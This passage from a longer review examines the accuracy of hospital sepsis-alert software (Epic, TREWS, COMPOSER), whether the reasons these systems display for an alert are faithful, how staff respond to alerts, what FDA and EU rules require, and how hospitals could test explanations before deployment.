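Some press coverage makes the current adult model look worse than it is. TechTarget's article on the child model gives the adult model a score of 0.65, from a pooled analysis of earlier studies, for telling septic patients from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic points out in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of those studies tested first-generation models. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 in the evaluation by Wong and colleagues.

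Even these newer figures may be too favourable. As in COMPOSER's evaluation, a false alarm could count as correct if it led staff to take cultures and give antibiotics. Wong and colleagues required only two doses of antibiotics, compared with four days in COMPOSER's evaluation, so a doctor had less time to notice the mistake and stop treatment before the alarm counted as correct.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model replaced the old one, which suggests that the switch did not create many extra cases. But all four health systems were already using Epic's alerts, so the comparison can't show how many cases exist only because staff responded to an alert.

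### TREWS and its commercial version

The Bayesian Health device that the FDA cleared in April 2026 is a commercial version of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system. In the study behind the clearance, the device raised 1,895 flags across 7,732 hospital visits, and 221 of the flags (11.7%) were correct. The FDA counted a flag as false if the patient never had sepsis or if the flag came outside the 24 hours around the start of sepsis.

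Staff may care more about how many of the flagged patients had sepsis. The device flagged 185 of the 233 patients with sepsis in time and 784 of the 7,499 without it, so about 19% of these flagged patients had sepsis. Its sensitivity was 79.4%. The developers had aimed for a confidence interval with a lower bound above 80%, but the lower bound was 74.2%. The FDA still cleared the device, based on its overall performance.

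The original TREWS looked more accurate in daily use. Henry and colleagues report that it raised 31,591 alerts over two years in five hospitals, and that staff confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The accuracy may have been higher partly because the software waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, as clinicians wanted something they could verify. But the 38% seems to rest on the judgement of staff who had just seen the alert and its listed measurements, whereas physicians in the FDA study reviewed the records afterwards. If a convincing explanation led a doctor to confirm a false alarm, the system would look more accurate than it was.

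### When the software withholds a prediction

COMPOSER marks a case as indeterminate when the data look unfamiliar. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of this safeguard on records from two US healthcare systems. *A Deep Learning Model to Predict Sepsis Early* (Physician's Weekly, 2022) reports that the software withheld a prediction for 20% of episodes without sepsis and 8% of episodes with it, and that there were 75% to 85% fewer false alarms.

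Withholding a prediction would help most when a faulty reading makes a patient's data look strange. It would help less with the earlier ulcer patient, whose combination of findings is common in the records of septic patients. Withholding a prediction also means that staff get no warning about a patient with sepsis while the case remains indeterminate.

One of the developers told Physician's Weekly that the software increases confidence that its alerts "are likely real and should be acted upon". That claim is too strong, because about one alert in five was correct at the threshold San Diego later chose. An alert there is a good reason to examine the patient, but most patients who trigger one don't have sepsis.

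The table compares the systems. The figures come from different patients and definitions of sepsis, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System | What the figure covers | Share correct | Alerts for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, children | Alerts in emergency departments | 3% | 33 |
| Epic, adults, first version | Flagged visits and stays | 7–14% | 7–14 |
| Epic, adults, second version | Flagged visits and stays | 13–26% | 4–8 |
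| Bayesian Health device | Individual flags | 11.7% | 9 |
| Bayesian Health device | Flagged patients | 19% | 5 |
| TREWS | Alerts that staff evaluated | 38% | 3 |
| COMPOSER | Alerts at San Diego's threshold | About 20% | 5 |

The accuracy of sepsis alerts has long varied widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in emergency departments in which between 5.8% and 54% of alerts were correct.

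### What the screens give as the reason

TREWS marks the most important measurements with stars, Bayesian Health's device summarises possible contributing factors, and COMPOSER lists the top inputs in the nurse's message. Any of these explanations may look much the same for a septic patient as for one who is bleeding.

Another weakness of the TREWS stars is that the software tests only one measurement at a time. If blood pressure and lactate give the model much the same information, neither might get a star, even though together they raised the alert.

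The FDA's summary of the Bayesian Health device reports tests of how accurate the flags were, how the software handled missing data and how well staff could use it. The summary gives no results on whether the listed factors were the ones that raised the score.

Staff can also misread an accurate list. TREWS learned combinations of measurements that signal risk, but most of the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed could not say how its logic differed from that of the hospital's previous alert. Some assumed that TREWS, like the previous alert, checked each measurement against a fixed limit. A doctor who believes this could take a starred lactate to mean that the lactate alone had exceeded its limit.

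They did not think this mattered much. None fully understood the model, and they did not expect knowing its reasoning about a particular patient to change their decisions. They had learned when to trust it from watching how it behaved, from colleagues and from published studies. Henry and colleagues also found that busy staff had little time to explore features such as the importance of each measurement. If staff rarely look at the stars, they will rarely be misled by an unfaithful one or use an accurate one to catch a false alarm.

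### What the outcome studies measured

The main outcome study of TREWS followed patients at five hospitals while staff used the system. It analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software had flagged before they received antibiotics. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for differences between the patients. This is a relative reduction of 18.7%.

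The result is encouraging, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how quickly clinicians responded. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts faster for patients with obvious sepsis and more slowly for patients with several illnesses, who were more likely to die for other reasons. The researchers also compared quick with slow responses to the same software, so the study doesn't show how patients would have fared without it.

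Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 adults with sepsis who were treated in two San Diego emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2023, before and after COMPOSER was introduced. They linked the alert to a fall of 1.9 percentage points in the in-hospital death rate, a relative reduction of 17%. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the software's effect from other changes over the same period. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, an editorial about this study, notes that few medical AI models reach randomised trials and even fewer of those show meaningful benefits.

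To defend its sepsis model for children, Epic cites a 2025 evaluation from Atlanta, apparently *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model*. When the model's score crossed the threshold, a message interrupted the nurse, and staff then met to discuss the child. Once the alert was in use, children received their first rapid dose of fluid 16.7 minutes sooner on average. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, though this result was borderline.

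In the same evaluation, before the alert was introduced, 45 of 741 children with sepsis (6.1%) died within 30 days, compared with 52 of 1,114 (4.7%) afterwards. The difference was not significant. The share of visits that ended in a sepsis diagnosis rose from 0.28% to 0.34%, while deaths among children with sepsis hardly changed as a share of all visits, from 1.7 to 1.6 per 10,000. The death rate among children with sepsis may therefore have fallen partly because a larger number of mildly ill children met the definition.

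The researchers did not compare patients whose clinicians saw reasons for an alert with patients whose clinicians saw only the alert, so none of these studies isolates the effect of the explanations. If TREWS and COMPOSER did save lives, the benefit could have come entirely from clinicians reaching the bedside sooner. The mortality figures also cover only patients who had sepsis, so they leave out any harm to patients who set off a false alarm.

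### How staff respond

Staff respond to some systems far more often than to others. They entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

Better explanations are unlikely to account for most of this gap. The TREWS team met clinicians before launch, trained them, adjusted the system based on their comments, and asked them on screen to reply to each alert. TREWS alerts were also correct more often. Suchi Saria, who worked on the research with Henry and colleagues, founded Bayesian Health, which sells the commercial version, so independent studies of how staff respond to that version would be valuable.

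Staff who respond to an alert don't always change the patient's care. In a study of 362 sepsis alerts, 30% of nurses and 9% of providers (the doctors and others who direct treatment) reported managing the patient differently because of the alert. Doctors may often have known about the problem already, while nurses could respond by checking the patient more often or calling a doctor. These figures are self-reported and don't show whether the changes followed true or false alerts.

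### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue leads staff to ignore both true and false alerts, while automation bias makes them more likely to treat patients after either kind. Even a convincing list of reasons for a false alarm won't affect treatment if the nurse closes the message without reading it.

Staff in the same hospital may miss some alerts and question others less. A nurse who has closed twenty alerts that night may miss the one about a septic patient. When another nurse takes an alert seriously and phones the doctor, the doctor may assume that somebody has already checked it and question it less.

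Reducing false alarms could therefore lead to more unnecessary treatment, even as it helps septic patients. The table compares two invented systems that each raise 100 correct alerts a month. It uses the 13% and 89% response rates above as the share of alerts that staff read.

| | Less accurate system | More accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 100 | 100 |
| False alerts | 900 | 300 |
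| Share of alerts that staff read | 13% | 89% |
| Correct alerts read | 13 | 89 |
| False alerts read | 117 | 267 |
| Unnecessary treatments, if staff treat after 20% of the false alerts they read | 23 | 53 |

The second system produces a third as many false alarms but leads to more than twice as many unnecessary treatments, because staff pay attention to it. If greater trust or persuasive explanations also raised the treatment rate after false alerts from 20% to 30%, the number of unnecessary treatments would rise to 80. The second system may still be much better overall, since staff read 76 more correct alerts. But a hospital that tracked only the number of false alarms would conclude that it had reduced the risk of unnecessary treatment.

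### Treatment after false alarms

Azamfirei and colleagues warn that false alarms may lead to unnecessary tests or treatment, and that an alert should not trigger antibiotics automatically. One of COMPOSER's developers gave Physician's Weekly a similar warning about inappropriate antibiotics, and added that a false alert could distract staff from another life-threatening problem. Neither gives figures for how often these harms occur.

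San Diego's figures show that many false alarms reach a doctor. For more than half of COMPOSER's alerts, nurses there chose to notify the doctor immediately. If 20 of every 100 alerts are correct and nurses pass on all 20, they must also pass on more than 30 of the 80 false ones. The true number could be higher, because nurses may not have passed on every correct alert. The one-in-five figure comes from earlier work on the same threshold, so this is only an estimate.

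A nurse doesn't make a mistake simply by telling a doctor about a false alarm, because the nurse can't know that it is false. Treatment may also be reasonable for a patient who turns out not to have sepsis. In the review of COMPOSER's false alarms described earlier, there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection in most of the patients, and some may have needed antibiotics anyway. A count of antibiotics given after false alarms would therefore overstate the harm unless it excluded patients who had another reason to receive them.

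The harm could still be substantial, because alerts flag far more patients without sepsis than with it. In the FDA study, the Bayesian Health device flagged 784 patients without sepsis. If a quarter of them (196) received antibiotics only because of the flag, they would outnumber the 185 septic patients whom the device flagged in time. The study did not measure treatment, so the real share could be much smaller.

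Researchers could estimate how much unnecessary treatment alerts cause by comparing flagged patients who didn't have sepsis with similar patients whose scores fell just below the threshold. Both groups would include people whom doctors would have treated anyway, so if the flagged group received more antibiotics and fluids, the alert would be the likely reason. This comparison would measure the combined effect of the alert and its explanation. To measure the effect of the explanation alone, a hospital would have to include it in some alerts and leave it out of others.

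### Why harm from an explanation would be hard to trace

The outcome studies of TREWS, COMPOSER and Epic's models were not designed to trace an injury to an explanation. Incident reports are another possible source of evidence. Hospitals and manufacturers report device problems to the FDA, and many countries have national systems for reporting safety incidents. ECRI, a non-profit organisation that studies patient safety, also collects reports. It is unclear whether any of these reports describes a case in which an explanation of an alert led to the wrong treatment.

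Public databases of AI incidents need careful reading. The OECD's *FDA Approves AI System for Early Sepsis Detection, Reducing Mortality* (2026), an entry about TREWS in an international monitor of AI incidents, records the FDA's decision and a reported benefit but describes no injury. A simple count of entries about sepsis software would include it as an incident. The entry also states that the system reduced deaths from sepsis by nearly 20%, although the study behind that figure could not establish that the software was the cause.

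The absence of reports would prove little, partly because many of these systems have operated without the duties that apply to medical devices. Bayesian Health (2026) states that continuous sepsis monitors have historically been outside FDA oversight. The company has a commercial reason to stress this, because its own monitor was the first to gain clearance. Clearance brings a duty to report adverse events linked to the device. Bayesian Health must also follow a plan for monitoring the accuracy of its flags, but the FDA's summary of that plan doesn't mention checking the listed factors.

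Even a careful investigator could miss the role of an explanation. In the earlier ulcer case, the records would show the abnormal findings, an order for antibiotics and a late call to the endoscopy team. A doctor could have made the same mistake without any software, so the incident report would probably describe a delayed diagnosis. Even an investigator who knew that an alert had fired would struggle to tell whether the doctor had responded to the alert, its list of reasons or the measurements, because the alert and reasons appear on the screen together and the measurements are also in the chart.

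The doctor may not be able to answer the question either. In several of the experiments described earlier, clinicians' opinions of an explanation did not match its effect on their decisions. A doctor who remembers thinking of sepsis at once may not know whether they did so before or after reading the list.

Investigators also need to know what was on the screen, and hospitals don't always keep that information. Henry and colleagues could not compare TREWS with the hospital's previous sepsis alert because they had no records of the old alerts. To study an explanation, investigators need a record of the score and reasons shown when the alert fired, because both can change within the hour as new results arrive. Developers may also retrain the model later, so running the current version on the old data might produce a different list of reasons from the one the doctor saw.

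COMPOSER is a partial exception, because it records in the patient's chart both its score and the inputs that contributed most to it. An investigator in San Diego could look up the reasons listed for an alert, and researchers could check whether certain lists of inputs tended to precede unnecessary antibiotics. To find out whether a list was faithful, they would also need the version of the model that produced it and the exact data the model used.

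## What should be shown before an explanation reaches the bedside

Researchers disagree about whether hospitals should show staff these explanations at all. Some would rather test the alerts thoroughly and leave the reasons out. Others think clinicians need reasons to catch the software's errors and to answer for their own decisions.

### The case for testing the model instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam set out the first view in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods are unlikely to explain decisions about individual patients reliably. They see rigorous validation, both where developers built the model and elsewhere, as a more direct route to safe software, and they caution against requiring explanations.

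Doctors often judge treatments by their effects on patients, without knowing how the treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers found out how it relieves pain. A hospital could likewise judge a sepsis alert by whether patients do better when staff use it. This test can detect harm even if nobody has guessed the cause.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Ghassemi, argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that qualified experts should certify AI systems by checking their predictions against real outcomes. They also argue that when a simpler second model is used to explain a complex one, either the explanation is unfaithful or nobody knows whether it is faithful. If the simpler model reproduced the complex one completely, the complex model would no longer be a mystery and would need no explanation.

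Staff rarely need the complete explanation that this argument rules out. Rerunning the model with a normal breathing rate, as suggested for the loose-sensor case, would correctly show whether the alert depended on that reading, even if the rest of the model stayed unexplained.

A bigger difficulty is that developers often don't do the validation that is supposed to replace explanations. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) cites an analysis of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices. Developers had validated 22 of them in randomised trials, 148 prospectively and 144 on past data, so at least 207 had none of these kinds of validation.

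### The case for giving reasons

A doctor who knows from validation that one alert in five is correct still can't tell whether a particular alert is. The best argument for explanations is that they could help staff judge individual alerts. If the screen shows which reading raised the score, a nurse can check that reading.

*Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) describes the ability to trace a recommendation's logic as a patient safety measure. Staff could use it to catch faulty data before a procedure, notice odd behaviour during it and look for the cause if something went wrong. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) adds that if clinicians don't know why a model made a prediction, they can't identify errors and nobody can assign responsibility for them.

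All these benefits depend on the explanation being faithful. An investigator who trusts an unfaithful list will blame the wrong input. Abbas and colleagues reviewed 62 studies and found no research that evaluated the faithfulness of explanations, clinicians' trust or usability in real settings. Barki and colleagues themselves warn that explanations produced after the fact may not reflect how a model reached its output.

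The argument from responsibility is also weaker for doctors than for hospitals. A doctor who gives antibiotics can justify them with the patient's symptoms and test results, without knowing how the software calculated its score. But a hospital that keeps using an alert after a series of mistakes needs to know what caused those mistakes.

Surveys don't settle the dispute. Hekler and Buettner cite one in which dermatology patients gave explanations more weight than accuracy (26.6% compared with 20.6%), and a British citizens' jury in which 86% to 92% of participants chose accuracy over explanations for healthcare.

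Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, asked a panel of staff, patients, carers and students at Geneva University Hospitals what they would need before accepting AI. The most common requirement, supported by 84% of participants, was human review of automated decisions. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on explanation methods and their limits hardly changed what the panel asked for. The panel was small and self-selected, but its priority makes sense. Relying on human review still calls for caution, because a convincing explanation of a false alarm could make the review less thorough.

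The two sides are closer than they appear, because Ghassemi and colleagues want evidence that software works, and an explanation is part of the software if it changes what staff do. Validating the alert alone can't show whether adding a list of reasons leads staff to treat more of the right patients or more of the wrong ones, so someone has to test the alert and the reasons together.

### What the FDA requires

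US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not legally binding. The current version, which the FDA (2026) issued on 29 January, sets out four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitoring equipment;
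- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline;
- it supports a health professional's decision and does not replace their judgement;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and tested the software. The screen should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or corrupted data. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram but fails the criterion, partly because staff can't see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

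Adding such a list doesn't qualify a sepsis alert for the exemption. The FDA reasons that a professional facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alert, and that automation bias increases when people must act quickly. It therefore classes software that warns of sepsis as a device, along with software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to detect deterioration.

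Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical, though its examples give some idea. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events, but it will if the same software predicts an event within 24 hours. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), the FDA has also eased its recommendations on how much developers should disclose. A summary of the method is enough if the intended user can understand the basis of the software's recommendation.

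The guidance does not call for evidence that the variables on the screen influenced the recommendation. It notes that some developers may need to test usability, but a usability test can show only that staff understand the list, not that the listed variables affected the recommendation. Developers of less urgent software therefore have a reason to display key variables but no duty under this guidance to check them.

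Alerts that count as devices are subject to other rules, but those don't clearly require proof that an explanation is faithful either. Hekler and Buettner report that about 96.7% of AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Bayesian Health used this route for its sepsis monitor. Hekler and Buettner also report that draft FDA guidance from January 2025 treats explainability as an important factor but not a requirement.

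It is also unclear how consistently the FDA applies its view of sepsis alerts. Hekler and Buettner list Epic's sepsis model as exempt from review before sale, which is hard to reconcile with the guidance.

Rules for explanations written by language models may still change. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

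### What the EU requires

In the European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act, *Article 13* requires high-risk systems, which include much medical AI, to be transparent enough for the hospitals deploying them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Developers must provide instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, so a system can comply without explaining each alert.

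The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires developers to make it possible for the people in charge to interpret a system's output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system. A list of the factors behind an alert might help staff interpret it but could also increase automation bias, so a developer could satisfy one part of the article while undermining another. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses how to check that a system meets these requirements.

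Neither article requires proof that an explanation is faithful. The closest requirement is Article 13's rule that instructions must be correct. If a manufacturer states in its instructions that the screen shows what caused the alert, a regulator could ask for evidence. But a manufacturer could avoid this by describing the factors as "potentially contributing", as in the clearance document for Bayesian Health's device.

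These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* (2026) confirms that the later date covers medical devices.

A system on the market before August 2028 will have to meet the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a manufacturer may keep selling new units of a model if its design stays the same. An alert that goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore remain outside the rules for years, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030.

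The duties could also become narrower, because the Commission may limit particular requirements where other product laws offer equivalent protection. The European Parliament had wanted the duties to stop applying directly to any regulated product, but the final law made that change only for machinery.

### The CLIX-M checklist

Since the law doesn't specify how to test an explanation, developers need another standard. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, propose one for explainable AI, or XAI. They drew on interviews and other qualitative research with clinicians and on earlier studies. The checklist has 14 items in four groups:

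| Group | What developers should assess or report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for |
| Clinical attributes | Relevance to the task; fit with clinical reasoning; usefulness for deciding what to do |
| Decision attributes | Correctness; confidence; consistency; robustness if several methods are combined; whether it captures causes |
| Model attributes | Links to the course of the patient's illness; bias and fairness; use in finding faults; overall interpretation; limitations |

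Clinicians rate each of the three clinical attributes on a four-point scale. The scale for usefulness, for example, runs from "not actionable" to "highly actionable". Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding the ratings together, because an explanation can be relevant without being useful.

The item on finding faults is especially relevant to false alarms. To meet it, developers compare the main factors behind correct and incorrect predictions, which would show whether true and false alerts come with similar lists of factors.

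But none of the items requires developers to change the listed inputs and check whether the score moves. "Correctness" means agreement with a known answer, such as which vital sign later set off an alarm. "Consistency" means that explanations stay the same under small design changes and that different methods agree. An explanation could meet both criteria and still name a factor that the model hardly used.

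Brankovic and colleagues suggest that screens for clinicians should show only highly relevant factors that staff can act on, but this could create faithfulness errors. They give length of stay as an example of a factor to leave out or make optional. In their own earlier tests, length of stay and other administrative factors often came first in the explanations of the tree models. If such a factor really raised the score, leaving it out would give staff a more sensible but less faithful list. The screen could at least state that the software has left out an important factor.

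The checklist also sets no pass mark, because Brankovic and colleagues think the right threshold depends on the use. They call the checklist provisional and plan to seek agreement among a wider group of experts, test it in the field and eventually validate it at several institutions. In August 2026, Barki and colleagues wrote that it still needed validation in clinical settings. Brankovic and colleagues present no data on whether explanations that do well on the checklist lead to better treatment.

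### Five studies, from records to wards

A hospital could gather the missing evidence in stages, starting with studies that put no patient at risk. The limits in the table are examples, and the hospital should set its own before seeing any results.

| Study | What to measure | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness on the hospital's own records | How far the score falls when testers replace the listed factors with ordinary values, compared with the same number of unlisted factors | For false alarms, the listed factors matter no more than unlisted ones, or over 5% of lists omit a reading that triggered the alert by itself |
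| Silent run | Accuracy of live alerts, faithfulness on live data, and how often the list changes when the patient's condition has not | Explanations fail the first test on live data, or over 10% of lists change without a clinical reason |
| Experiment with clinicians | Share of patients treated after true and false alerts, with and without the explanation | Treatment after false alarms may rise by more than the benefit to septic patients would justify |
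| Randomised comparison in use | Unnecessary antibiotics and fluids, delays in treating sepsis, and delays in finding other illnesses | Patients without sepsis suffer more harm, and septic patients don't benefit enough to outweigh it |
| Continuous monitoring | Faithfulness and treatment after false alarms, checked every month | Either becomes worse than the agreed limit, or the hospital can't reconstruct what staff saw |

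The hospital should use its own records because a model may behave differently with new patients, as the heat maps did in Hanoi. It should also report false alarms separately, because studies that check explanations against later events can't include false alarms.

Testers need to replace closely related measurements, such as lactate and blood pressure, together. They could also take each reading not listed in the explanation, one at a time, and replace it with an ordinary value to see whether the alert stops. This would expose errors like the one in the loose-sensor case. If they check 300 randomly chosen false alarms and find no such omission, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of false alarms have one.

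In a silent run, the software works on live data but nobody treating patients sees its output. This would reveal problems that tidy historical records can hide, such as laboratory results that arrive late. It also gives a fairer estimate of accuracy, because staff can't respond to an alert they never see by ordering the cultures and antibiotics that would make a false alarm count as correct. This advantage is smaller if the hospital already uses another sepsis alert.

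The experiment with clinicians needs to include both true and false alerts, each with and without the explanation. A further group could see a sensible but unfaithful explanation, a comparison missing from existing experiments. Researchers should tell participants how often alerts are correct on the ward, because people may trust software less if half of its alerts in the experiment are wrong.

Researchers also have to measure treatment after true alerts, because clinicians may reject good advice. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite controlled studies in which this was the more common and more serious problem.

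A rise in treatment after false alarms could be acceptable if enough septic patients also benefited. Let v be the share of alerts that are correct, ΔT the rise in treatment after true alerts and ΔF the rise after false ones. B and H are again the benefit of treating a patient with sepsis and the harm of treating one without it. The explanation does more good than harm if:

v × ΔT × B > (1 − v) × ΔF × H

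which rearranges to:

ΔT > ΔF × [(1 − v) / v] × (H / B)

An explanation that is acceptable with one alert could be harmful with another that is correct less often. Suppose the explanation raises treatment after false alarms by 10 percentage points, and B is four times H. If 38% of alerts are correct, as TREWS staff judged, treatment after true alerts must rise by more than 4 points for the explanation to do more good than harm. If 20% are correct, it must rise by more than 10 points. If 3% are correct, the figure for Epic's model for children, it must rise by more than 81 points, which is impossible if staff already treat a fifth of the septic children.

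Good results in an experiment may not carry over to a busy ward, so the next study should involve real patients. Staff would still receive every patient's alert, but only a random half of the alerts would include the explanation. Afterwards, reviewers who don't know which version staff saw would decide which patients had sepsis and which had another good reason for antibiotics. Bjelogrlic and colleagues also call for randomised trials of transparency measures that track outcomes that matter to patients.

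Monitoring has to continue after the trial, since developers retrain models and hospitals change how they record data. For every alert, the hospital should store the score, the explanation exactly as it appeared, the input data, the model version and the staff's response. Article 13 requires developers to describe, where relevant, how hospitals can collect and store a system's logs, but it doesn't explicitly require those logs to include the explanation.

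### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose clinicians treat 30% of patients after false alarms without an explanation, and researchers want to detect a rise to 40% with one. They want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it exists (80% power), and a 5% chance of finding a difference in either direction if there is none. The number of decisions needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

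Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.40 and p̄ is their average, 0.35. The two terms in the square brackets are about 1.322 and 0.565, so:

n = (1.322 + 0.565)² / 0.10² ≈ 356

This assumes that every decision is independent. But some clinicians treat more readily than others, so ten decisions by one doctor provide less information than ten decisions by ten doctors. To allow for this, researchers multiply the total by:

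1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of decisions per clinician and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same clinician. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs about 680 decisions, or 68 clinicians. The whole experiment needs 136 clinicians, and each of them would also have to judge some true alerts.

If every clinician judged some alerts with explanations and some without, about 320 decisions of each kind could be enough, because researchers could compare the same clinician's decisions with and without explanations. But a clinician who has learned from the explanations which findings the software uses may then judge the unexplained alerts differently.

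Smaller effects require much larger studies to detect. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would require about 1,380 independent decisions in each group, or about 2,620 with the same allowance for clinicians.

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that an explanation is safe. Suppose a study has 340 decisions in each group, and clinicians treat 30% of patients after false alarms both with and without the explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about 7 percentage points fewer patients treated to 7 points more. If the hospital had decided that a rise of 5 points was unacceptable, the study would be too small to rule it out.

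The trial on real wards may need even more decisions if the hospital shows explanations on some wards and not on others, because staff on the same ward may influence one another. With 100 false alarms per ward and a correlation of 0.05 between decisions on the same ward, the required sample is 5.95 times as large. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would then take about 2,120 false alarms, or 22 wards, in each group. Hospitals that together have 1,000 false alarms a month could collect enough for both groups in a little over four months, if 44 wards took part.

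### Alternatives to explaining the score

An explanation must also help staff judge an alert better than other methods do. Four alternatives have some support, though researchers have rarely compared them directly on a ward.

A model can be simple enough for staff to follow the whole calculation. NEWS2, a score based on vital signs, adds three points for a breathing rate of 25 or more and none for a rate of 16. The list of points is the full calculation, so it can't misrepresent how the score was reached. If a loose sensor records 44 and a nurse counts 16, the nurse can subtract three points and see whether the patient still needs an urgent review.

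A simple model may be less accurate. Hekler and Buettner note that simple models such as decision trees handle large numbers of inputs poorly, and only 6.5% of NEWS2 alerts were correct in the ambulance records described earlier. Since different studies cover different patients, a hospital should compare a simple score and a complex model on its own records before concluding that it needs the complex one. A simple model also wouldn't help with the bleeding ulcer, because infection and blood loss would add the same points to the score.

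The screen could show staff how uncertain an alert is, for example by stating that about one in five patients with this alert has sepsis, or that an important test result is missing. Of the options, this one has the best support from computer tests. In a study by Chapagai and colleagues, the model's confidence separated true from false X-ray flags better than its heat maps did at every hospital.

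There is less evidence that clinicians use such figures well. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave a model's probabilities too little weight. Brankovic and colleagues warn that details about uncertainty can overload busy people. A single figure based on the hospital's own recent alerts would be quick to read, and the hospital could check it every month.

Withholding predictions when a patient's data look unfamiliar, as COMPOSER does, can reduce the number of false alarms, which neither a faithful explanation nor a clear probability can do by itself. But some patients with sepsis also go without a prediction, so a hospital would need to make sure that staff don't take a missing prediction as a sign that the patient is fine.

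The screen could show only the alert and let clinicians open the explanation if they want it. This would save time and might encourage them to form their own view first. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite research in which designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance but were somewhat harder to use. They also cite evidence that an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the advice easier than accepting it blindly.

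Explanations that users can explore may also be easier to understand. Afroogh and colleagues describe Hoffman's analysis of 34 explanation systems, which found that interactive ones contributed most to users' understanding but were the least used. None of this research shows what nurses and doctors would do after a real sepsis alert. Clinicians who used TREWS had little time to explore its features, and a doctor who has already accepted a false alarm has little reason to ask for an explanation.
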